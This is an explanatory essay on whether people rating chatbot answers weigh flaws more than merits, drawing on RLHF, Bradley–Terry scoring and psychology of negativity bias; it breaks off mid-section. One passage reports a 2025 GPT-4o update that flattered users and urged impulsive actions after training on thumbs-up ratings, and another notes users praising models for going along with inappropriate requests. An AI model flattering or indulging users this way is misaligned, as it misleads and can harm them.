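# Do human raters of AI responses penalize flaws more than they reward merits?

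## What does it mean for raters to penalize flaws more than they reward merits?

Companies that build AI chatbots ask people to compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or to score a single answer. They use thousands of these judgments to train the chatbot to give answers that people prefer. This technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic version with three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' questions. Next, they collect *preference data*, the recorded judgments of which response is better or how good each one is, and use it to train a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts how people would judge a new response. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher predicted scores.

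*Raters* are the people who judge AI responses, whether they are paid annotators, experts or volunteer users. They may mark a response down for a factual error, a rude tone or dangerous advice, and mark it up for precision, tact or a useful extra detail. They penalize flaws more than they reward merits if a flaw lowers their opinion of a response more than an equally large merit raises it. If they do, training a system on their judgments discourages flaws more strongly than it encourages merits. Psychologists call the general claim that bad things affect people more than equally intense good things negativity bias.

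### How people judge responses

In a *pairwise comparison*, the rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The most common version also asks how much better it is. Lambert's *Preference Data* shows two scales for this. One has five points, from a strong preference for A through a tie to a strong preference for B. The other, from early work at the AI company Anthropic, has eight points, so there is no midpoint for a tie. However, the Anthropic researchers reduced the eight points to a win or loss before training their reward model.

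NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent example, with more than 40,000 comparisons on a scale from −3 to +3 without a zero. Three to five raters judged each pair and justified their choice in a sentence or two. Raters could also declare that neither response was valid, and Wang and colleagues removed every pair for which even one rater did so. They had already excluded tasks with potentially harmful or profane material. Both steps leave fewer of the worst responses in the data available for fitting models, which matters for a study of flaws.

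A single comparison also doesn't show why the rater preferred one response. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct in any absolute sense. A rater may prefer A to B because A has a merit that B lacks or because B has a flaw that A avoids, and the recorded data are the same either way.

An *absolute rating* is a score for one response on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5. The thumbs up and thumbs down buttons in a chat window are an absolute rating with two possible scores. Developers can convert ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-scoring response with a lower-scoring one.

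A *rubric* splits the judgment into parts. Experts write a list of criteria, each with points, and a grader checks which criteria a response meets. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the rubrics in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations from OpenAI. Each criterion targets one expectation, such as factual accuracy or following instructions, and has a positive or negative point value. Human judgment enters when physicians set the points, but it may not enter during grading, since an AI model can do that.

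The raters are a mixed group. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions through two outside vendors. They required relevant degrees for science questions and software engineering work experience for code. PRISM, a dataset that the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recommends, covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries and responses from 21 language models. It also records participants' demographic backgrounds. Other judgments come from ordinary users, who click thumbs up or down, or choose between responses from two anonymous models on the public website Arena.

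### From comparisons to scores

The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, turns wins and losses into numbers. It gives each response a score u and ties the chance of winning to the difference between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(u_A − u_B)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal scores each have an even chance of winning, since σ(0) = 0.5. If A's score is higher by 1, raters should prefer A in about 73 of 100 comparisons, since σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The odds are then 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1. In general, the score difference is the *log-odds* of A winning, so a researcher can calculate it from how often A wins.

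To fit a reward model, developers adapt a language model to output a single number, the score u, and use it to score both responses in each recorded pair. The loss for a pair is −log σ(u_chosen − u_rejected). This is about 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

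Only the differences between scores matter in this model. Adding 10 to every score leaves every predicted probability the same, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists further assumptions: that one number captures a response's quality, that preferences are transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), and that it doesn't matter which annotator judges. Real preferences often violate these assumptions, but most researchers use the model anyway because it is simple and fits reasonably well.

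### Flaw weight and merit weight

Suppose a traveller asks how to get from an airport to the old town. A plain answer names the right train and the stop where to get off. A better answer adds the time of the last departure, and a worse one leaves out the stop. The answers differ only in completeness, and the better and worse answers each differ from the plain one by one detail.

Let the plain version mark the *neutral point*, the level of an attribute that neither raises nor lowers the overall judgment. The *flaw weight* is how far the judgment falls when the attribute drops one step below that point, and the *merit weight* is how far it rises when the attribute climbs one step above:

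flaw weight = u_plain − u_worse

merit weight = u_better − u_plain

Raters show a *negativity asymmetry* when they give a flaw more weight than the matching merit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters prefer the plain answer to the worse one in 73% of comparisons and the better answer to the plain one in 62%. The log-odds are about 1.0 and 0.5, so the missing stop has about twice the weight of the extra departure time. These log-odds add up to 1.5, so the model predicts that raters will prefer the better answer to the worse one 82% of the time, which a researcher can check against actual choices.

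These percentages do not establish that the plain version is neutral. Some raters may expect any competent answer to mention the last train. For them, the "better" version is normal and the other two are deficient, so the data contain two flaws and no merit. Comparisons alone cannot identify the neutral point, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Researchers have to set it using other information, for example by asking raters which version they would call just acceptable. Otherwise, a flaw weight of 1.0 and a merit weight of 0.5 show only that the second detail adds less than the first, which is ordinary diminishing returns.

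Carelessness shrinks the weights that raters give to flaws and merits but doesn't change their ratio, provided that raters are equally careless about both. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a commitment parameter, which is 1 for a rater who follows the model and 0 for one who labels at random. With a commitment of 0.5, the weights in the travel example would shrink to 0.5 and 0.25, which is still a ratio of two to one. Comparisons between groups of raters should therefore use the ratio rather than the size of either weight.

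### Three neighbouring questions

The claim that raters punish flaws could be taken to mean that users complain more often than they praise. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) examined 223 real chatbot conversations, filtered from 300, and found 101 cases where users commented on a response or asked again for what they wanted. Only 9 were positive. An automatic method, run on a much larger collection, extracted about 15 times as many negative examples as positive ones. The method was rough, and fewer than half of its finds matched the manual annotation. The negative class is also broad, since 37 of the 101 cases were users repeating or rephrasing a request and 24 were requests for clarification. Still, the imbalance is too big for labelling alone to explain. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025)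 annotated 109 conversations turn by turn and likewise found that negative feedback is frequent in later turns and praise is rare.

None of this measures how heavily people weigh flaws. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that users correct a model more often than they thank it because a correction may get them a better answer, while a thank-you gets them nothing. A person could weigh flaws and merits equally and still write only when something has gone wrong. A product could also collect mostly thumbs up because most of its answers are fine, even if users penalize each error heavily. Praise is also an unreliable sign of merit. When Liu and colleagues inspected the messages that drew positive feedback, they found users who praised a model for going along with inappropriate requests.

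Whether raters notice a flaw is separate from how heavily they penalize it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong, and raters can't penalize an error they don't see. Missed errors can make the measured flaw weight much lower than the weight among raters who notice the error. Suppose a factual error has a flaw weight of 2 among raters who spot it, but half of all raters miss it and choose at random. The correct response wins 88% of the time among raters who spot the error and 50% among the rest, or 69% overall, which corresponds to a weight of only 0.8. A visible merit with a weight of 1 would then appear to count for more than the error, although every rater who saw the error gave it twice that weight.

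OpenAI ran into a related difficulty in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal, that the small number of users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and that some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly" off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. It is unclear from this account whether the early users failed to notice the flattery, and so missed a flaw, or noticed it, enjoyed it and counted it as a merit.

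Whether raters penalize flaws more than they reward merits is a separate question from whether they should. Perhaps flaws should count for more, at least in medicine, and some projects write that view into their instructions. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI health assistants, requires graders of conversation quality to weight failures to deliver critical health information more heavily. Wang and colleagues told the raters of their multilingual data to penalize responses in the wrong language. Raters who penalize flaws more under such rules may just be following them, so their judgments would be evidence about the project's policy and only weak evidence about their own inclinations.

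### What counts as equal

The word "matching" makes the definition hard to apply. The weight raters give a flaw means little until we choose a merit to compare it with, and there is more than one way to choose that merit.

The most convenient way to match a flaw with a merit is by steps on a scale, such as one detail fewer against one detail more, or a 2 against a 4 on a five-point scale. But the steps may not be the same size. Wang and colleagues used one vendor's raters for general, science and code questions and another's for multilingual questions. On a scale from −3 to +3, the first group's verdicts bunched near −2 and +2, while the second group's peaked near zero. They suspect that the first vendor trains its raters, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts, though easier multilingual prompts could also explain the difference. Either way, "slightly better" may not mean the same thing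 in both groups.

A rating scale can also be designed with more room for penalties than for rewards. The grader in *PatientAgentBench* gives a 4 out of 5 when a conversation is too short to assess, and a 5 only when the assistant has actively demonstrated quality. From a starting score of 4, a response can gain at most one point but lose up to three, regardless of how the grader weighs flaws against merits.

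Points assigned by experts may offer a more reliable way to match a flaw with a merit of equal size. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) reports that each HealthBench criterion carries between −10 and +10 points, never zero. The score for a conversation is the sum of the points for the criteria that the response meets, divided by the highest positive total it could have earned. Suppose the physicians wrote two merits worth +5 each and one fault worth −5. A response with both merits and no fault scores 10/10. Either committing the fault or omitting one merit lowers the score to 5/10.

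The physicians chose those numbers, though. If they give a dangerous omission −10 because they consider it grave, the scale already reflects their own view of how much faults matter. Testing whether lay raters punish a −10 fault more than they reward a +10 merit then shows whether lay raters are harsher on faults than physicians are. That is a reasonable question, but it differs from whether lay raters penalize flaws more than they reward merits.

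One can also match flaws and merits by their consequences, such as the time, money or health lost or saved. In the travel example, the same choices by raters give different results depending on the method of matching. By steps, the missing stop weighed 1.0 and the departure time 0.5, so the flaw counted twice as much. Suppose a panel of travel agents had given the missing stop −8 points and the departure time +4. Per point, both weigh 0.125, and the asymmetry is gone. Now suppose the missing stop makes the average traveller lose 40 minutes and the departure time saves 5. Per minute, the flaw weighs 0.025 and the merit 0.1, so the merit counts four times as much.

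These divisions assume that a weight grows in proportion to points or minutes, which may well be false. Minutes are also easy to compare, whereas in medicine a researcher would have to decide how much clear and helpful explanation is worth one missed warning sign, and justify that decision, before reporting an asymmetry in either direction.

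## Why do psychologists expect bad to outweigh good, and when do they expect the reverse?

Psychologists also face the matching problem. Nobody can show, for example, that winning a lottery is exactly as good as losing the use of one's legs is bad. In 1965 the psychologist Norman Anderson found a partial way around this in an experiment on first impressions. He chose good and bad personality traits whose known favourability ratings were equally far from the neutral point. Participants read lists of these traits, each describing an imaginary person, and rated their overall impression of that person.

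Readers rated a person with only bad traits farther below the midpoint of the scale than they rated a person with only good traits above it. If people averaged the traits they read, as Anderson theorized, the two distances should have been equal. Readers also rated a person with both good and bad traits lower than the average of those traits. The same test would work for AI responses if raters first scored single features, such as a wrong date or a helpful example, and then scored whole responses built from features with equal and opposite scores.

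### Evidence for a general negativity bias

In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) present Anderson's result as one case of negativity bias, which they regard as a general rule. They define bad things as undesirable, harmful or unpleasant outcomes, and strength as causal impact. Losing $50, for example, upsets someone more than gaining $50 pleases them. They accept that many good events together can outweigh a single bad one. Their explanation is evolutionary. Someone who overlooks an opportunity may regret it, but overlooking a danger even once may be fatal, so natural selection would have favoured people who responded more strongly to threats.

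In a 1961 study of job interviews by Bolster and Springbett, interviewers who leaned towards hiring a candidate needed 3.8 unfavourable pieces of information to switch to rejection, while those who leaned towards rejection needed 8.8 favourable pieces to switch to hiring. Unfavourable information therefore seems to have counted about 2.3 times as much. But interviewers who lean towards rejection may start further from changing their minds than those who lean towards hiring. Baumeister and colleagues point out that hiring a bad employee may also cost a company more than turning away a good one. Raters of AI responses rarely bear any such cost themselves.

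Later experiments repeated Anderson's comparison in other forms. Hodges (1974) asked participants to rate pairs of traits and found that averaging predicted the impression only when both traits were good. If one or both were bad, the worse trait pulled the impression below the average. Hamilton and Zanna (1972) found that participants were more confident in their bad impressions than in their good ones. If raters of AI responses are likewise surer about flaws than about merits, they might choose more extreme options for flaws on scales that record how much better one response is. Flaws would then seem to weigh more partly because raters were more confident about them.

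Baumeister and colleagues couldn't run a systematic search on words as common as "good" and "bad", so they began with about 100 replies to an e-mail request sent to other psychologists, then looked further within each topic. They explicitly put agreement across many areas ahead of the strength of the evidence in any one of them. A collection built this way can show that the effect occurs in many settings, but not how often researchers looked for it and found nothing. An author of the review nevertheless maintained in the British Psychological Society interview *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things* that researchers who hoped to find a genuine exception never seem to have found one, though other psychologists believe they have found several.

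### Four forms of the bias

"Bad is stronger than good" can mean different things, and a test for one may miss another. Rozin and Royzman's 2001 paper, *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, separated four forms of negativity bias.

*Negative potency* means that a bad thing has more effect than a good thing of equal objective size. It most closely matches a flaw weight larger than the merit weight. Rozin and Royzman point out that potency is hard to demonstrate because few things besides money, weight and temperature have an objective scale for matching good with bad.

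*Negativity dominance* means that people judge a whole with good and bad parts to be worse than the sum of the parts' subjective values. Suppose someone finds losing $100 exactly as bad as winning $150 is good. If they still find the two together unpleasant, the loss dominates. Rozin and Royzman give the example that a cockroach ruins a delicious meal by briefly touching it, but nothing comparable can make a plate of cockroaches appetizing.

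A study of AI responses would miss dominance if it tested each change only on its own. In the earlier travel example, leaving out the stop lowers an answer's score by 1.0 in log-odds, and adding the last departure raises it by 0.5. If these effects add, an answer that does both should score 0.5 below the plain one, and raters should prefer the plain answer 62% of the time. If they instead prefer it 73% of the time, the combined answer scores 1.0 below, as though the departure time added nothing. Most real responses mix strengths and faults, so dominance may matter more in practice than potency.

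*Steeper negative gradients* mean that, as they get closer, aversion to a bad thing grows faster than attraction to a good thing. The best evidence is from Brown (1948), which measured how hard rats pulled towards food or away from an electric shock at different points in an alley. The pull away from the shock changed more steeply with distance. Raters don't move towards or away from a response, but Rozin and Royzman also describe work by the psychologist John Cacioppo and his collaborators that replaces distance with the strength of the good or bad thing. Weak good inputs have slightly more effect than weak bad ones, but strong bad inputs have more effect than strong good ones. If raters behave like this, a typo might count for less than a small helpful touch, while a dangerous error would count for far more than an excellent explanation.

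Research on impressions offers some support for this. In Fiske's *Attention and weight in person perception*, 126 undergraduates rated how likeable they found 16 people shown on slides, whose behaviour varied in how good or bad it was and how extreme. Baumeister and colleagues report that bad behaviour affected these ratings more than good behaviour did, especially when it was extreme. Finding no asymmetry for mild flaws in AI responses might therefore be little evidence about severe ones.

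*Negative differentiation* is the tendency to make finer distinctions among bad things than good things. For instance, people have more words for bad qualities than for good ones. Raters who write their own criteria might therefore list many kinds of fault and only a few kinds of merit, whatever weight they give to each.

Rozin and Royzman think dominance is the most robust of the four, and they trace the idea partly to Kanouse and Hanson's 1972 account of negativity bias. Kanouse and Hanson argued that people overweight the bad parts of something only when they can't be separated from the good parts. A rancid taste ruins a soup because nobody can eat only the good part. Most flaws in a written answer are easier to separate. A reader can skip a clumsy paragraph and use the rest. An error in the second line of a calculation is harder to separate, because every later line depends on it.

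Evidence about whether bad things also count for more on their own is mixed. Anderson's lists of only bad traits had more effect than his lists of only good ones, which supports potency. However, Rozin and Royzman emphasize a study by Lupfer, Weeks and Dupuis (2000), who compared entirely good descriptions of people with entirely bad ones and found no negativity bias. If Lupfer and colleagues are right, most of the evidence from first impressions is evidence of dominance. We would then have reason to expect a flaw to spoil an otherwise good response, but not to expect a flaw on its own to move raters further than a merit on its own.

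Kanouse and Hanson also offered an explanation that fits Anderson's result without assuming that people are especially sensitive to bad things. Most experiences are mildly good, so people's baseline lies somewhat above the midpoint of the scale. If the baseline is +1, a trait rated +2 is one step better than expected and a trait rated −2 is three steps worse, even though both are equally far from the midpoint. Raters who are used to competent chatbots may have a similar baseline.

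### Honesty and ability

In 1989 the psychologists Skowronski and Carlston proposed an explanation that also predicts when good should outweigh bad. They suggested that people sort others into categories, such as honest or dishonest, and give more weight to behaviour that helps tell the categories apart. The *diagnosticity* of a piece of evidence is how much a judge can learn from it about the underlying quality of a person or thing.

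A lie is usually stronger evidence about a person's honesty than a true statement is, because both honest and dishonest people tell the truth most of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dishonest person lies 30% of the time and an honest person 2%. A lie is then 15 times as likely to come from the dishonest person, while a true statement is only 1.4 times as likely to come from the honest one (98% against 70%). On the log scale used for the Bradley–Terry model, these ratios become about 2.7 and 0.34, so the lie is about eight times as strong as evidence, even though the judge has treated good and bad the same way.

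When people judge ability, by contrast, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Even a strong mathematician fails at most very hard problems, and a weak one almost never solves any. If the strong one solves 30% of them and the weak one 2%, the strong one is 15 times as likely to succeed on a given problem, but the weak one is only 1.4 times as likely to fail. As Baumeister and colleagues summarize the theory, only competent people achieve superior performances, but both competent and incompetent people can perform badly.

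In experiments published in 1987 and 1992, Skowronski and Carlston found that dishonest behaviour influenced participants' impressions more than honest behaviour, but intelligent behaviour influenced them more than stupid behaviour. According to Rozin and Royzman, someone who behaved very intelligently once and stupidly three times still came across as intelligent. By contrast, learning about immoral acts easily changed a good impression of someone's morals, while learning about good acts did little to repair a bad one.

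If raters judge AI responses in the same way, harm and rudeness should outweigh kindness. Almost any chatbot can produce a polite sentence, so a rater learns little from politeness, whereas an insult or a recommendation to mix dangerous chemicals suggests something is seriously wrong. But a brilliant answer to a hard question should raise a rater's opinion more than a poor answer lowers it.

This second prediction depends on the difficulty of the question. Strong mathematicians rarely get simple sums wrong, so failure on an easy question is much stronger evidence about ability than success is. By the same reasoning, a wrong answer to "What is 17 + 25?" should count heavily, and a wrong answer to a research-level problem should count very little. Raters who work mainly on easy prompts could therefore show a negativity asymmetry for accuracy, and raters who work on hard ones could show the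 reverse, even if both groups reason the same way. A dataset that pools easy and hard prompts might show no asymmetry because the two effects cancel.

A theory about people applies only loosely to single pieces of text, because a rater usually has to say which response is better, not what kind of system wrote it. Diagnosticity can still matter if the rater can't check everything. One invented reference among ten makes the other nine look doubtful, and a subtle correct point early in an answer makes the rest look more trustworthy. But a rater who has verified every claim has little left to infer, so diagnosticity gives no reason for a false claim to count more than a true one.

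The original evidence is also limited because Skowronski and Carlston asked participants to predict how someone would behave, not to evaluate them. Martijn, Spears and colleagues (1992) asked for overall impressions of people who combined a moral quality with a level of ability, such as corrupt and clever, or incorruptible and stupid. Participants rated every combination except the one with two good qualities lower than averaging the two qualities would predict. Bad information counted for more whether it concerned morality or ability. Choosing the better AI response is more like forming an overall impression than predicting behavior, which weakens the case for expecting brilliance to outweigh error. A user deciding which chatbot to rely on next month is making a prediction, so diagnosticity should matter more in that decision.

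More recent experiments cast doubt on both halves of the theory. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* (Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) used a task designed to be closer to meeting a group of strangers. In the first experiment, 72 students read about ten behaviours for each of eight people, one behaviour at a time, and updated a rating of that person's warmth after each. The behaviours were ordinary, such as arriving late at a meeting and falsely blaming a late bus. From the first to the last rating, scores for mainly warm people rose by 19.0 points on a 100-point scale, and scores for mainly cold people fell by 22.1. The difference was in the expected direction but wasn't statistically significant. A second experiment, with 96 students, tested competence. Scores for competent people rose by 18.3 points and scores for incompetent people fell by 19.8, again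 with no significant difference and no sign that competence counted for more than incompetence. A third experiment, which combined warmth and competence, didn't reproduce either effect.

Jørgensen and colleagues also asked the students in the first experiment how likely each person was to do warm or cold things in future. For people who had mostly acted warmly, the students rated warm behaviour 34.9 points more likely than cold behaviour. For people who had mostly acted coldly, they rated cold behaviour only 10.5 points more likely. The researchers conclude that warm behaviour had more influence, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But we can't tell from these ratings which kind of behaviour had more influence, because nobody rated a neutral person, and students may expect warm behaviour from most strangers. If the students would have rated warm behaviour 12.2 points more likely than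 cold for a neutral person, then both histories shifted their expectations by the same amount, 22.7 points. If they would have expected even more warmth from a neutral person, then cold behaviour shifted their expectations more.

Jørgensen and colleagues may have found so little in the ratings themselves because they deliberately used everyday behaviour rather than extreme behaviour. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* similarly argues that, for moderate moral traits, people think a moral person is more likely to act immorally than an immoral person is to act morally. Skowronski and Carlston's argument depends on the opposite, because one bad act is revealing only if good people hardly ever commit such acts. If honest people lied on 20% of occasions and dishonest people on 30%, a lie would be only 1.5 times as likely from a dishonest person as from an honest one. This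 suggests that a racist insult should count heavily against an AI response, while a slightly curt tone might not.

### Common merits and rare flaws

Unkelbach, Alves and Koch attribute the imbalance to people's environment. On their ecological account, good things are frequent and resemble one another, while bad things are rarer and more varied. People notice whatever is rare or unusual, and in most environments that is something bad. *Explaining Negativity Dominance without Processing Bias* (Unkelbach, Koch and Alves, 2021) discusses experiments by Shin and Niv, who explain both negativity and positivity biases in social judgments by how rare and diverse the events are.

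Freyer, Unkelbach and colleagues (2026), in *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition*, describe two proposed reasons why bad things would be more varied than good ones. The first is that many qualities are good only within a narrow range, so both too much and too little are bad. People can die of heat or of cold, for instance, and an answer can be too long or too short. The second is named after Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, which opens with the remark that happy families are all alike and unhappy ones are each unhappy in their own way. Something is good only if all its essential features are good, so a single bad one is enough to make it bad.

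The Anna Karenina principle fits technical answers well. Suppose a piece of code must meet five requirements. Only one combination of outcomes meets them all, while 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations include at least one failure. If each requirement is met 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 77% of programs meet all five, so successes are more common than failures as well as more alike.

Some direct evidence supports the similarity explanation. In the experiments reported in *Is good more alike than bad?*, people arranged words in space by similarity and placed good words closer together than bad ones. If raters see AI responses this way, two excellent answers may seem almost interchangeable, while a fabricated quotation and a rude remark each stand out. Raters may then remember and report flaws more easily than merits without reacting more strongly to bad things as such.

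The rarity explanation, unlike the one based on an evolved sensitivity to threats, predicts that the bias will disappear or reverse when flaws become common. Under the rarity explanation, according to Freyer and colleagues, there should be no asymmetry if how distinctive something is doesn't depend on whether it is good or bad. They suggest calling the threat explanation "valence-driven" and the rarity explanation "distinctiveness-driven", and express both in one mathematical model so that researchers can compare them. However, their model concerns the effort people put into processing good and bad things, and a rater could study a flaw closely and still subtract little for it.

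Evaluative conditioning provides a test of the ecological prediction. In these experiments, people come to like or dislike something neutral because it repeatedly appears alongside something good or bad. In 2001 Rozin and Royzman read the available studies as showing somewhat stronger effects for bad pairings. Sperlich and Unkelbach, in *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning*, reanalysed data from a meta-analysis and found no negativity bias. They think this is because such experiments usually present equal numbers of good and bad things, unlike everyday life. They therefore varied how often each kind appeared in a first set of studies with 785 participants. According to a plain-language article for In-Mind, rare things have more effect, whether good or bad.

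Applied to AI responses, the same design would separate the rival explanations. One group of raters could judge a batch in which one answer in ten contains an error, and another group a batch in which nine in ten do. Errors should weigh more in both batches if people are simply more sensitive to bad things, but correct answers should weigh more in the second if rarity is the cause. Both groups would need to judge the same pairs at the end, because otherwise they would differ in what they judged as well as in what they had come to expect.

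As chatbots improve, flaws become rarer, so the ecological account predicts that each remaining flaw will weigh more. Excluding harmful material from projects such as HelpSteer3-Preference could have a similar effect, since any harmful answer that remains is then very unusual. Flaw weights measured in different years or projects would therefore not be comparable, even if the raters hadn't changed.

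Psychologists disagree about whether explanations based on rarity and information support a negativity bias or replace it. Rozin and Royzman treat them as support, because rare bad events carry more information and so have more effect. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, a 2018 article, objects that these are competing explanations. If a bad event has more effect only because it is informative, then its unpleasantness adds nothing, and an equally informative good event would have the same effect. The distinction matters for preference data because a bias towards bad things would affect raters whatever they were rating, whereas an effect of information would vary with the prompts and responses they see.

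### Losses, gains and the size of λ

Economists and psychologists have tried to measure the asymmetry most precisely with money, where it is easy to match a loss with a gain. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as the money they have now. A common form of its value function is:

v(x) = x^α, if x is zero or a gain

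v(x) = −λ(−x)^α, if x is a loss

The exponent α describes how quickly extra money loses its effect. With α = 0.88, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, doubling a gain makes it only about 1.84 times as valuable. The *loss-aversion ratio* λ says how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. If λ is 2, losing a dollar counts twice as much as gaining one. Their 1992 estimate of λ was 2.25. If the reference point is the neutral point and x is one step on a scale, λ equals the flaw weight divided by the merit weight.

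Researchers can estimate λ by offering people bets on coin tosses. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) keep the possible gain at $6 and vary the possible loss. Someone who accepts the bet when the possible loss is $4 but refuses it when the loss is $5 has a threshold between the two, so their λ is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

Yechiam and Tarabeih report three recent meta-analyses that give different typical values of λ, which is 1 when losses and gains count equally. Brown and colleagues found a mean of 1.96 across 150 studies, while Walasek, Mullett and Stewart found 1.31 across 17 studies. Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues and found 1.07, not significantly different from 1, for bets that had gains and losses of equal size and that did not appear in order. Yechiam co-authored both the lowest estimate and the paper that compares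 all three, so he is a party to this dispute.

The restriction to equal sizes and no ordering suggests one reason for the disagreement, which is that the list of bets can produce a high λ by itself. Suppose the losses in a list rise from $2 to $7 in steps of $1 while the gain stays at $6. A participant with no firm opinion may accept the first three bets and refuse the last three, which gives a λ of 1.35. If the list is extended to a loss of $10 and the participant again switches near the middle, accepting losses up to $5 or $6, λ falls to 1.1 or 0.93, even though the participant is no less afraid of losing.

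The range of amounts can have a similar effect. If gains run up to $40 and losses only up to $20, a participant who judges each amount by its place in its own range will treat a $20 loss like a $40 gain and appear to have a λ of 2. Restricting the analysis to equal gains and losses removes this distortion, but some people may still be loss-averse. A λ of 1.07 that is not significantly different from 1 is compatible with a small asymmetry, and an average near 1 could combine people who fear losses with people who chase gains. Walasek and colleagues also confined their analysis to risky choices, so part of the gap between 1.31 and 1.96 may come from which studies they included.

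Rozin and Royzman regard loss aversion as one of the best-documented examples of negativity bias, but in their own unpublished data, simple losses and gains of money didn't reliably show it. The effect was clearer for possessions. People who had just received an object at random often wanted about twice as much money to give it up as others would pay to get it. Rozin and Royzman suspect that money encourages people to calculate.

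Although λ is often near 2, we can't infer that a flaw in an AI response counts about twice as much as a merit. Raters normally lose nothing when a response is bad, and their reference point is unclear. In a pairwise comparison, a rater who reads response A first may take it as the standard and regard a detail missing from B as a loss, while a rater who reads B first may regard the same detail in A as a gain. The form of the scale can also affect how people feel about losses and gains. As the dispute over λ shows, an uneven list of bets can create or hide an asymmetry. A dataset with many mild merits and a few severe flaws, or the reverse, could do the same.

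Using AI models in place of human raters wouldn't provide independent evidence about the size of the asymmetry. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave language models the text of the three meta-analyses and offered them bets. The models made more loss-averse choices when the text reported more loss aversion, even though it described loss aversion as a bias. A model that grades responses harshly may be reproducing what people have written about negativity.

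### Book reviews and algorithms that make mistakes

Two well-known studies come closer to the rating of AI responses. *The Effect of Word of Mouth on Sales* (Chevalier and Mayzlin, 2006) compared sales of the same books on Amazon's and Barnes & Noble's websites to separate the effect of one site's reviews from a book's general popularity. Better reviews increased a book's relative sales on that site, and in most samples, one-star reviews had more impact than five-star ones.

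This apparent negativity asymmetry has several possible explanations. Reviews on both sites were overwhelmingly positive. If buyers expected a typical book to get four stars, a five-star review was one step above the norm and a one-star review was three steps below, so a three-to-one ratio in their effects would be consistent with equal weight per step. One-star reviews were also rare, so the ecological account would predict the same result. Buyers may also have suspected that some five-star reviews came from the author's friends. Sales figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

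Bad reviews don't always hurt sales, either. *Positive Effects of Negative Publicity* (Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen, 2010) found that negative *New York Times* reviews reduced sales of books by established authors but increased sales of books by relatively unknown ones. A bad review at least tells readers that the book exists. The reviews and the market were different from those in Chevalier and Mayzlin, so this isn't a failed replication, but it shows why sales are a poor substitute for people's opinions. A review could lower a reader's opinion of a book and still lead them to buy it. Raters of AI responses have to read both answers, so a flaw can't help a response by drawing attention to it.

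In five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants saw an algorithm make forecasts, a human make forecasts, both or neither, then chose whether the algorithm's or the human's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm forecast, and make mistakes, had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. People also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

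In these experiments, people thought less of the algorithm after seeing a mix of good and bad forecasts from it, so in that sense its errors outweighed its successes. But the experiments mainly compared an algorithm's error with the same error by a person, not with an equally large success. People may also have expected the algorithm to be nearly perfect from the start. If so, an accurate forecast would only have met their expectations, while every miss would have counted against it.

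In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people who received advice after making a numerical estimate generally gave it more weight if they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This can be consistent with the apparently opposite result above, because most participants had no chance to see the algorithm fail. People may trust an algorithm at first and withdraw that trust when they see it err. If so, how much raters penalize an error in an AI response would depend on how reliable they believed the system was before they read the response. A rater who has seen only flawless responses may mark down a wrong date by a very different amount than one who has just corrected several mistakes.

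## How can preference data show whether flaws outweigh merits?

Market researchers faced a version of this problem long before companies trained chatbots on human judgments. A delivery company, for example, may want to know whether late parcels annoy customers more than early ones please them, to decide whether to prevent delays or speed up its best routes. Many researchers answer such questions with *penalty–reward analysis*, which Brandt proposed in 1987. It uses a regression to estimate separate effects for low and high performance on each attribute.

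Customers state how satisfied they are overall and rate each attribute, for instance from "much worse than expected" to "much better than expected". The researcher then fits this equation to their answers:

overall = b₀ + Σ (p_k·Low_k + r_k·High_k)

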